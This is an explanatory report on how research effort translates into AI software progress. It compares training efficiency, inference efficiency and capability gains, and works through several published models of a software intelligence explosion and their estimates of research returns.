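# Returns to research effort in pretraining, post-training and inference efficiency

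## The kinds of software progress and how each feeds back into AI research

Artificial intelligence systems improve partly because developers buy more and faster chips, and partly because of software progress, which means better algorithms, data, training methods or tools. A company may find a way to train a model with less computation ("compute"), teach an existing model new skills, give it better tools, or run it more cheaply. There is no reason to expect a year of research to produce equal progress on each of these, and economists and AI researchers have started to ask which yields the most progress for the same effort.

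The question has some urgency because AI systems now do much of the research themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the share of its approved code written by its AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure alongside statements from OpenAI and Google. Once AI systems do most or all of the work, the number of researchers depends on how much each copy costs to run, and their quality depends on how well the company trained them. Progress might then speed itself up without new hardware, which the literature calls a software intelligence explosion. Whether this would happen depends on how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, which nobody has yet measured separately for each kind of software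 progress.

### How a model is made and used

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, which handles text as tokens (words or fragments of words). In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in enormous amounts of text or other data. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, illustrates progress at this stage by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to a two- to fivefold improvement per year. Some of the gain may not come from pretraining, since gpt-oss-20b was also trained in step-by-step reasoning and GPT-3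 was not.

Reasoning training is part of the next stage, post-training, which covers all the adjustments developers make to the model after pretraining. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company trained its GPT-5.6 models for efficiency as well as success, so that they work through tasks more directly and accomplish more with each token.

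A trained model only produces text. To act as an agent that can search files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, it needs scaffolding, the software that supplies tools, memory, prompts and control loops. One user request to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can trigger a long series of model calls, and waste in one call recurs in all the others. OpenAI's engineers therefore cap a tool's output at 10,000 tokens by default and load the descriptions of many tools only when the agent needs them. They also add new material only at the end of the agent's history, so the servers can reuse their computation on the earlier part.

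Finally, inference is running the trained model to produce output. Rewriting kernels, the low-level code that performs the model's arithmetic on the chips, accounted for much of OpenAI's recent saving and cut the total cost of serving its models by 20%. OpenAI also gained from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at a time and the main model checks them in a single pass. This is more efficient than generating them one by one, and a better draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient.

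An improvement made at one stage can have its benefit at another. For example, training GPT-5.6 to use fewer tokens is post-training work, but it makes inference cheaper. It is therefore more useful to sort improvements by effect than by stage.

### Efficiency, capability and effective compute

Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Inference efficiency, which some authors call runtime efficiency, is how little compute it takes to run a model at a fixed level of performance. Developers can improve inference efficiency by reducing either the number of tokens the model uses on a task or the compute used per token. A capability improvement lets AI do new tasks or do existing ones better.

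Developers can convert training efficiency into capability. Suppose a new method makes training four times as efficient. A developer can now build last year's model with a quarter of the compute. More likely, it will use all its compute to train a better model, which the old method would have needed four times the compute to match. That factor of four is the new method's compute multiplier. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, so a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 operations.

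This measure is convenient, but Epoch AI warns that it simplifies. It assumes that a method's multiplier is the same for small and large training runs, but some methods help large runs far more. It also covers only training. A faster kernel lets a company run more copies of a model without making any of them better, so including that gain in the same measure requires a way to convert gains in inference efficiency into equivalent gains in training.

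### The feedback loop

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 describes a small example of AI improving AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship model, autonomously rewrote production kernels. It also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. Each efficiency gain lets the same chips run more copies of the model, and some of those copies can work as automated researchers looking for the next gain.

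Gains in training efficiency give the company a more capable model for the same training budget. Its automated researchers are therefore better, whereas gains in inference efficiency let it run more of them. In both cases, the improved system can return to research almost immediately. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, which is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

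Against this stands the familiar trouble that the easy ideas go first. To weigh the two forces, most authors borrow an equation from the economics of growth, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* traces to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software on the chosen measure, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is the research effort, human or automated, at a given moment. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort at that moment increases the speed. If λ is 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, E^λ / A^β. If effort stays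 fixed and β equals 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under full automation with fixed hardware, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The software then supplies the research effort, and if E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1 (λ > β), each doubling of software raises the growth rate, because the extra research labor more than offsets the greater difficulty of finding the next ideas. When r is below 1, the extra labor does not fully offset that difficulty, and progress slows but does not stop. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

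Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three subfields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than at the start. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last.

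The speed of the acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio, and this part of the result is rather fragile. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same law of motion but caps λ at 1. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but increases the time to a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 32.

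A more basic difficulty is deciding what A should measure. If it measures inference efficiency, software progress translates simply into research effort, because halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets the same chips run two. If it measures training efficiency, progress produces more able researchers, and converting that into research effort requires an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a more able one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call the assumption potentially questionable. Epoch AI similarly cautions that its estimates of r for computer vision and reinforcement learning rest on training efficiency and data efficiency, neither of which exactly matches a model in which r = 1 is the threshold. The existing estimates for AI research nevertheless use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether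 the returns on inference efficiency are similar.

The equation also omits data and experiment compute, both of which researchers need. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, and is separate from the compute used for final training runs or for running the automated researchers. If these inputs do not grow along with the research workforce, an r above 1 overstates the case for acceleration. And r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will at some point approach physical limits.

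### How running costs set the size of the workforce

How many automated researchers could one company run? In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's working day. They put OpenAI's inference compute at enough for about 10^13 tokens, or ten trillion, a day. For a researcher-day they take 5 × 10^5 tokens, the average output of AI models in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The division gives:

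10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, so the workforce could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that AI systems with the skill of expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The figure of 5 × 10^5 measures activity more than accomplishment, because a model that works for eight hours may not accomplish what an expert does in that time.

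The method comes from Epoch AI, whose October 2025 estimate depends heavily on the divisor, the number of tokens that equal a working day. Epoch AI put this number at 240,000 based on human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute, and at 800,000 to 8 million based on the tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length. It combined the two into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

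Better software also reduces the number of tokens needed per researcher-day. Suppose post-training and scaffolding cut the tokens per task to a quarter. A researcher-day then takes 1.25 × 10^5 tokens, and the same chips support 80 million researchers, or 8 million to 800 million with the same allowance for error. A fourfold fall in the compute per token has the same effect, because the company can then generate 4 × 10^13 tokens a day. Together, the two changes increase the workforce sixteenfold, to 320 million. Falls of this size are plausible. The main estimate that Tadepalli adopts, which other researchers inferred from the prices of a small set of open models, is that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year, excluding hardware gains. At that pace, a fourfold fall takes about 14 months.

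Quadrupling the number of researchers, however, multiplies the speed of progress by only 4^λ in the law of motion, which is a doubling if λ is 0.5. A single cut in cost, no matter how deep, raises the speed once. Progress keeps accelerating only if further cuts come fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them.

A fourfold gain in training efficiency does not directly change this sum. The company gets a better model, but the count of researchers may fall if that model is larger or generates more reasoning tokens. The count can also vary widely between models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027, running the most capable current models around the clock, could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Running a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same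 chips could supply the hours of 8 billion. These figures do not account for the quality of the work.

Companies already need computing power to run AI models for their own research. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Tokens are an input, and research output may have grown much less, but every token still takes computing power to generate.

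Opinions differ on how much can be inferred from the number and cost of automated researchers. One approach measures every kind of gain on a single scale, so that better and cheaper researchers count alike. Tadepalli treats ability and cost separately, argues that an explosion needs fast progress on both, and expects cheaper inference to be the limiting factor. Others think that a more capable researcher can do what no number of weaker ones can, in which case the ability of the best copy matters more than having 20 million copies. Others expect the quickest gains to come from post-training and scaffolding, because developers can improve an existing model without waiting for a new pretraining run. Some attribute past pretraining gains largely to scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with training compute, while others attribute much of the progress to better data. The disagreement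 is partly about whether more researchers can substitute for better ones, and partly about whether research effort produced the past gains at all. The second question matters because an r estimated from years of fast-growing training runs may be too high if hardware stays fixed.

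## The view that all kinds can be counted on one scale

A developer can often convert one kind of software gain into another. OpenAI used better software mostly to make GPT-3.5 Turbo faster and cheaper than GPT-3.5, but used it to make GPT-4 more capable. Eth and Davidson (2025) give these examples in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and note that the line between efficiency and capability is fuzzy in practice.

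If a company can choose between more automated researchers and better ones, then some number of extra copies would speed up its research as much as a given improvement in quality. Converting each gain into its equivalent number of extra copies puts all gains on one scale. The law of motion then needs only one measure of software, A, and one value of r, which is convenient because nobody has separate data for each kind of progress.

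Leaving out progress that is hard to convert would also bias the answer. Eth and Davidson consider new capabilities much more important than pure efficiency, because most of AI's growing economic importance has come from new abilities and little from cheaper versions of old ones. If they are right, simply counting copies misses most software progress.

### One software term for training and running

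Davidson (2023) built an influential model of this type for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The median of his simulations is about three years. He assumes that an AI system's abilities depend on the effective compute used to train it. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, this assumption ranks all current and future systems on a single scale.

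Davidson does keep the compute needed to train AI separate from the compute needed to run it. His best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations to train and 10^16 operations per second to run. But the same software term multiplies both kinds of compute:

effective training compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

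number of AI workers ∝ software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on running them

When software efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as many chips to train a given system, and each chip can run twice as many copies of it.

Astral Codex Ten quotes a worked example with a lower training requirement. A company trains human-level AI with 10^32 operations over four months (about 10^7 seconds), so its chips perform 10^25 operations per second. It then uses a tenth of this capacity, or 10^24 operations per second, for software research. Each copy of the AI takes 10^16 operations per second, so the company can run 100 million copies. All operations are counted at the 2020 level of software, and any later improvement in algorithms raises training capacity and running capacity together.

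On a single scale, a method that reduces only training compute is treated as if it also reduced the compute needed to run the system. This matters little for Davidson's purpose, because companies in his simulations rarely lack the compute to run the systems they have trained. Under his best-guess requirements, they could run about ten trillion copies by the time they had trained the first. The distinction matters much more when comparing returns on the two kinds of efficiency.

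Davidson also assumes that developers can trade training compute for running compute. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. A company might therefore do a training run ten times smaller than full automation would otherwise require and make up the difference by giving the model 100 times as long to think. Davidson guesses that such trades could shrink the necessary training run by a factor of ten to a thousand, possibly more. Including them brings his best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years. These trades support the idea that ability can be converted into an equivalent amount of running compute, although he infers the conversion rate from a handful of examples.

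His equivalent of r is 1.25, meaning that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces 1.25 doublings of software. He calls the spending estimate shaky. He also assumes that software doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements in specific domains suggested one to two years. His figure is based on spending, while later estimates are based on the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labor increases than when all research inputs increase.

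### Converting gains into copies

Eth and Davidson examine training and inference efficiency separately, but conclude that both double about every six months. They base part of their reasoning on the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It found that a developer with a fixed amount of training compute gets the best performance by scaling model size and the amount of data equally. Training compute is proportional to model size times data, while the compute for producing each token is proportional to model size alone. If a new method reaches the old performance with a model Z times smaller, the developer also needs Z times less data, so training takes Z² times less compute but producing each token takes only Z times less.

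If all progress were of this type, training efficiency would double twice each time inference efficiency doubled once. But many improvements help both equally, and some techniques, such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), are meant to reduce only the compute needed to run a model. Eth and Davidson expect these differences to roughly cancel out. OpenAI's measurements in image recognition fit that expectation well. The compute needed to run a system at fixed performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months for running and every 16 months for training.

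The evidence for language models is less clear. Eth and Davidson cite a doubling time of about 8 months for training efficiency, which leaves out post-training, and a halving time of 3.6 months for the cost of running a model, which partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They use six months for both, roughly the average, so the equal rates are partly a result of the averaging. They also warn against adding the gains together, because a company can use an improvement in training efficiency to make a cheaper model or a more capable one, but cannot count the whole improvement towards both.

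Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) builds on this work and explicitly defines a doubling of software. Software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of the AI in parallel. An improvement in ability or thinking speed also counts as one doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as twice as many copies would. Research labor is then proportional to software by definition, and progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1. The uncertainty is now in how many doublings a given improvement in ability or speed counts as.

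Forethought's median model can convert a gain in thinking speed into an equivalent gain in software. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Having the same researchers think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, because adding researchers makes them get in each other's way more. Matching that with extra copies alone would take 30^(0.5/0.3), or roughly 290 times as many, so a 30-fold gain in speed counts as a 290-fold gain in software. The result depends heavily on the penalty for working in parallel, for which Forethought knows of no good evidence.

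Ability is harder to convert to a single scale. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The same increase can also correspond to many other combinations of number, speed and ability.

### Forethought's estimate of r, step by step

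Forethought starts from an Epoch AI analysis of training efficiency in computer vision, which it considers the best data available. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. A preliminary analysis suggested a somewhat higher value for language models, but Forethought does not adjust for that. The 1.4 figure comes from computer vision in years when hardware was growing fast, so Forethought adjusts it five times to estimate the value for fully automated research on fixed hardware.

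Forethought first adjusts r for gains in capability. It estimates that a doubling of training efficiency, spent on a better model, is worth two doublings of parallel copies. This is between the 1.7 doublings suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Half a doubling of the estimate comes from lower running costs. If the developer had bought twice the compute instead, the Chinchilla rule would have made its model √2 times as large and as expensive to run, whereas better software gives the same ability without that expense. The adjustment doubles r from 1.4 to 2.8.

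Forethought next multiplies r by 1.45, raising it to about 4, to allow for post-training, scaffolding and prompting, which the data on training efficiency leave out. These techniques can make AI more capable and perhaps much faster, but their returns may diminish steeply if the underlying model stays the same. Both considerations are sensible, but the factor of 1.45 doesn't come from a measurement.

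The third change lowers r by a quarter, to 3, because experiment compute would stop growing. In the past, researchers could run more experiments of a given size every year, which helped them find better algorithms. But the number of experiments at close to the largest scale has not risen, because the largest training runs have grown along with the supply of chips. Post-training work also depends less on large experiments. The size of the cut is Forethought's judgment of how these points balance.

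Fixed hardware may also make improvements harder to find, because many past improvements may have come from easy, untried ideas that each new scale of hardware offered. To remove the effect of growing hardware, Forethought compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI tracked the compute needed for a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI used another method and found a doubling time of 9 months. Multiplying 3 by the ratio of these doubling times, 9/16, gives 1.7.

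Both doubling times are measurements, so this step has more empirical support than the allowance for experiments. But the two studies cover different periods and use different methods, so attributing the whole gap to hardware scale is an interpretation. Forethought notes that holding performance fixed differs slightly from holding hardware fixed, because the amount of hardware needed for a given performance falls over time. Progress at a fixed hardware scale might be slightly faster than OpenAI's figure implies.

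The last deduction is for ideas getting harder to find as software nears its limits. Forethought assumes that software can improve by about ten more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and that r falls from 1.7 to zero in equal steps along the way, or by 0.17 for each order of magnitude. Epoch AI's estimates imply an improvement of one order of magnitude about every two years. Forethought deducts for three by 2030, which lowers r to about 1.2.

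Estimates of how far efficiency is from its limits are mostly guesswork. Forethought estimates that a human brain uses 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning, and assumes that training the first AI to automate all AI research will take 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore improve efficiency by four orders of magnitude, give or take two. Forethought estimates that another four to ten orders of magnitude might be possible beyond that, for example through better data and learning algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints.

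The result is so close to 1 that small changes in the judgments can push it below 1. Without the factor of 1.45 for post-training, the same calculation gives about 0.8. If software had only six orders of magnitude left to improve, the result would be about 0.85. Using 1.7 for capability instead of 2 gives almost exactly 1.0, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. Forethought accounts for much of this uncertainty by giving r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about 60% of the probability above 1. Still, the median is best read as a sign that r could easily be above or below 1.

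Even at 1.2, progress accelerates only slowly. Under Forethought's median assumptions, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before (2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1))), compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Most of the speed in Forethought's median case comes from the initial eightfold speedup in software progress from full automation. Software has recently doubled about every three months on Forethought's scale, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days.

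The three-month figure also depends on the capability conversion. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Forethought shortens this to six months to include post-training, then halves it to three because training efficiency also brings better capabilities. The factor of 2 therefore both raises r and doubles the assumed recent speed of progress. On this basis, Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten.

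### Counting efficiency gains only

Forethought also estimates r without converting ability into copies. This version counts only inference efficiency, so a doubling of software means that the same chips can run twice as many copies. The estimate still starts from the 1.4 for training efficiency, which Forethought translates into a figure for inference using the Chinchilla rule that a fourfold gain in training efficiency yields a two- to fourfold gain in inference efficiency.

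Take a model with 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 2 trillion tokens of training data. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 operations

Running the model takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 for each token. Now suppose a new method reaches the same performance with half the parameters and half the data. Training takes:

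6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 operations

Training now takes a quarter of the original compute, but this fourfold gain has only halved the compute needed to run the model, to 10^11 operations per token.

The gain in inference reaches fourfold if the whole saving in training comes from making the model smaller. A model with 25 billion parameters, trained on the original 2 trillion tokens, also takes 3 × 10^23 operations to train, but only 5 × 10^10 per token to run. The gain can also fall below the range. If better data let the developer train the original 100-billion-parameter model on a quarter of the tokens, training would again take a quarter of the operations, but running the model would take as many per token as before.

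A fourfold gain in training efficiency (two doublings) brings a two- to fourfold gain in inference efficiency (one to two doublings), so each doubling of training efficiency brings between half a doubling and a full doubling of inference efficiency. Applied to an r of 1.4, this gives 0.7 to 1.4. Forethought puts the figure at about 1, then raises it to between 1 and 2 because some techniques make models more efficient to run without making them more efficient to train. Developers can distill a large model into a smaller one, prune parts of a network that contribute little, quantize its parameters (store them with less precision), or cache the results of earlier computation. The size of this increase is again a judgment, since nobody has measured how much research effort went into each technique.

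This check makes the case for acceleration less dependent on the factor of 2 for capability. But the 1.4 figure comes from years when hardware was growing, and the main estimate fell a long way once Forethought allowed for fixed hardware. If the cuts for experiment compute and hardware scale applied here in the same proportions, a range of 1 to 2 would become roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The cuts may well be smaller for inference research, where a fixed set of chips could be less of a handicap. Without direct evidence of this, efficiency gains alone do not put r safely above 1.

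### The missing exchange rate

Chan and colleagues object that nobody knows how a single quantity should trade off efficiency against capability, or even one type of efficiency against another. Eth and Davidson, who developed the approach, are co-authors of the paper. The paper still uses a single A, and justifies this with two extreme cases.

In one case, all software progress makes AI cheaper to run, and A measures inference efficiency. In the other, all software progress improves training efficiency and so makes AI more capable, and A measures training efficiency. In both cases, the paper assumes that research effort E is proportional to A, so acceleration requires r to be above 1.

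The proportionality is almost a matter of arithmetic for inference efficiency, but it is an assumption for capability, and if it is wrong, the threshold for r changes. Suppose E rises in proportion to A^θ, so that each doubling of training efficiency is worth θ (theta) doublings of the workforce. The growth rate then rises with A only if θ × r is greater than 1. Chan and colleagues in effect set θ to 1. Forethought's estimate for capability corresponds to a θ of 2, so an r above 0.5 on training efficiency would be enough for acceleration. If θ were 0.5, r would have to be above 2, and Chan and colleagues' average of 1.4 would mean progress slows down.

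This also makes the published values of r harder to compare than they look. Forethought's r includes θ and deductions for fixed hardware and future difficulty. Chan and colleagues' 1.4 is an average of historical estimates without these adjustments, so the two numbers are close mostly by coincidence.

Training and inference efficiency can share a threshold and have different values of r. Returns could be 1.4 for training and 0.8 for inference, or the reverse, and both would be compared with 1. Actual progress is a mix of the two, and the mix can change as companies move researchers to whatever work gives the best returns. Forethought acknowledges that its model does not separate pretraining from post-training, or capability gains from inference gains, and sees no reason to expect a bias in either direction. Chan and colleagues think that a proper estimate would measure training and inference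 efficiency together and weigh one against the other, which would require data on both that nobody has yet collected.

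## The view that cheaper inference is the limiting factor

Counting every gain on one scale implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If researchers differed only in how much they produced, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, and enough copies of a weak AI system would match any strong one.

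Tadepalli therefore distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of that work a given stock of chips can produce. In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires both to rise quickly, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. His estimates suggest that AI is taking over new tasks fast enough, but they give roughly even odds that output per chip is rising fast enough.

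### Research as a set of complementary tasks

In the model, AI research consists of a continuous range of tasks, and progress requires all of them. Human researchers can do any task, but AI can do only a share α (alpha), which Tadepalli calls capability. On those tasks, each unit of compute produces ν (nu) units of work, and he calls ν efficiency. The model counts only the inference compute that runs automated researchers. The amount of this compute, Z, and the number of human researchers, L, are both fixed.

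Tadepalli uses "capability" and "efficiency" in unusual ways. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do something that only humans could do before. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, he counts that as efficiency, because AI could already do the task, though most people would call it a capability improvement. He also uses "effective compute" to mean the research labor that the chips supply, X = ν × Z, measured in human researchers who could do the same work. The term usually means training compute adjusted for better software.

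The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. How far it does so depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, the most neglected task determines total output. The closer σ is to 1, the more easily plenty of work on some tasks compensates for a lack of it on others. If the developer assigns people and chips so as to get the most research done, research output R is:

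R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, this simplifies to:

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

The formula holds until α reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, the chips must cover so many tasks that moving some people back to automated ones raises output, which then equals L + X.

The table shows the research output of a company with 100 human researchers when σ is 0.5, scaled so that their output without AI is 100.

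| Automated labor (X) | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers' worth | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 researchers' worth | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |

If AI can do half the tasks, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises output by only 9% from a baseline of 364. Even unlimited chips would raise it only to 400, because the 100 people still have to do the other half. With 1,000 researchers' worth of automated labor, raising capability from 90% to 99% of tasks adds almost nothing, because the chips can't supply any more labor. Improving both efficiency and capability raises output from 364 to 10,100.

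### Why an explosion needs both

For any σ between 0 and 1, research output has two ceilings:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

L + X is the total supply of human and automated labor. The other ceiling is the company's output with unlimited chips, when only the human-only tasks limit it. If the human-only share halves, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task, and those tasks also make up a smaller part of the whole. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling therefore quadruples.

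Both ceilings rise as software improves. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to A^η (eta), where A is the level of AI technology, and that the human-only share, 1−α, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu). A follows the same law of motion as in the single-scale models, with research output R in place of research effort E and a constant δ (delta) that sets the overall speed:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

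Suppose that human-only tasks are no obstacle. X eventually dwarfs L, so research output rises in proportion to A^η and the growth rate in proportion to A^(λη−β). The growth rate keeps rising only if λη is greater than β, which Tadepalli writes as a condition on the efficiency returns:

r_E = λη / β > 1

Now suppose that chips are unlimited and only the human ceiling matters. That ceiling rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), so the same substitution gives a condition on the capability returns:

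r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

In the long run, output follows whichever ceiling rises more slowly, so an explosion requires both the efficiency returns (r_E) and the capability returns (r_C) to exceed 1. Here r_E is the familiar r applied to inference efficiency, and r_C is the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If only efficiency improves fast enough, research runs into a Baumol effect, in which some activities become extremely productive but the ones that lag behind set the overall pace. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed amount of automated labor has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the population of automated researchers is fixed, and in growth models where ideas get harder to find, a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential progress.

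### Estimating the efficiency returns

The technology level A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β directly. Tadepalli gets around this by assuming that research input and technology both grew at steady rates in recent years. Steady growth in technology means that the growth of research input just offset the rising difficulty of ideas, or in symbols that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of research input. The unknowns then cancel, leaving:

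r_E = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

He puts the growth of efficiency at 0.92 a year, a weighted average of four published estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. He measures growth in natural logarithms, so efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. His measure of research input is the number of staff at frontier AI companies, which has grown at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, since late 2022. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

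The choice of which researchers to count affects r_E at least as much as the efficiency data does. Tadepalli gives the most weight to an estimate of efficiency progress from open-weight models, which many organizations develop, but his staff figures come from OpenAI and other leading laboratories. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, but he leaves this figure out of his range for research input. Using it would raise r_E to about 4.4.

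The periods do not match either. His main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, whereas the staff figures go back to late 2022. If hiring sped up after the release of ChatGPT, software progress may not yet reflect the larger workforce, and dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff would then understate the returns.

### From task lengths to the share of research that AI can do

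The capability side is harder to estimate, because no public list of AI research tasks records which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far it has automated each one, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli instead infers the share of tasks that AI can do from the length of task it can complete.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It has skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half. The horizon therefore describes how long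 tasks take people, not how long the model runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31 from the human completion times for METR's tasks. At that value, each doubling of the horizon leaves 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of the work that only people could do before. If people still did half of all research work, one doubling would cut their share to about 20% and another to about 8%.

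The human-only share thus shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon. The horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023, which is a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are:

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Without rounding the inputs, he gets 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the human ceiling about 11-fold. This leaves plenty of room for error in the horizon trend, since r_C would still be 1 if the horizon doubled only every 15 months and his other inputs stayed the same.

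The other inputs are less certain. The estimate of k rests on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. Including all tasks above one hour in the fit lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. Nobody has estimated σ for automated and human researchers, so Tadepalli takes its value from a model of how AI might affect economic growth. Setting σ to zero instead lowers r_C to about 1.3, and making both changes lowers it to about 0.5. METR chose the tasks for testing AI, and their mix of lengths may differ from the mix in a company's research.

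There is also no sharp line between tasks a model can and can't do. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People can therefore still be needed for some short tasks long after the model's horizon exceeds the length of those tasks. Because the tasks are complements, the ones left to people could slow research out of proportion to their small share of the hours.

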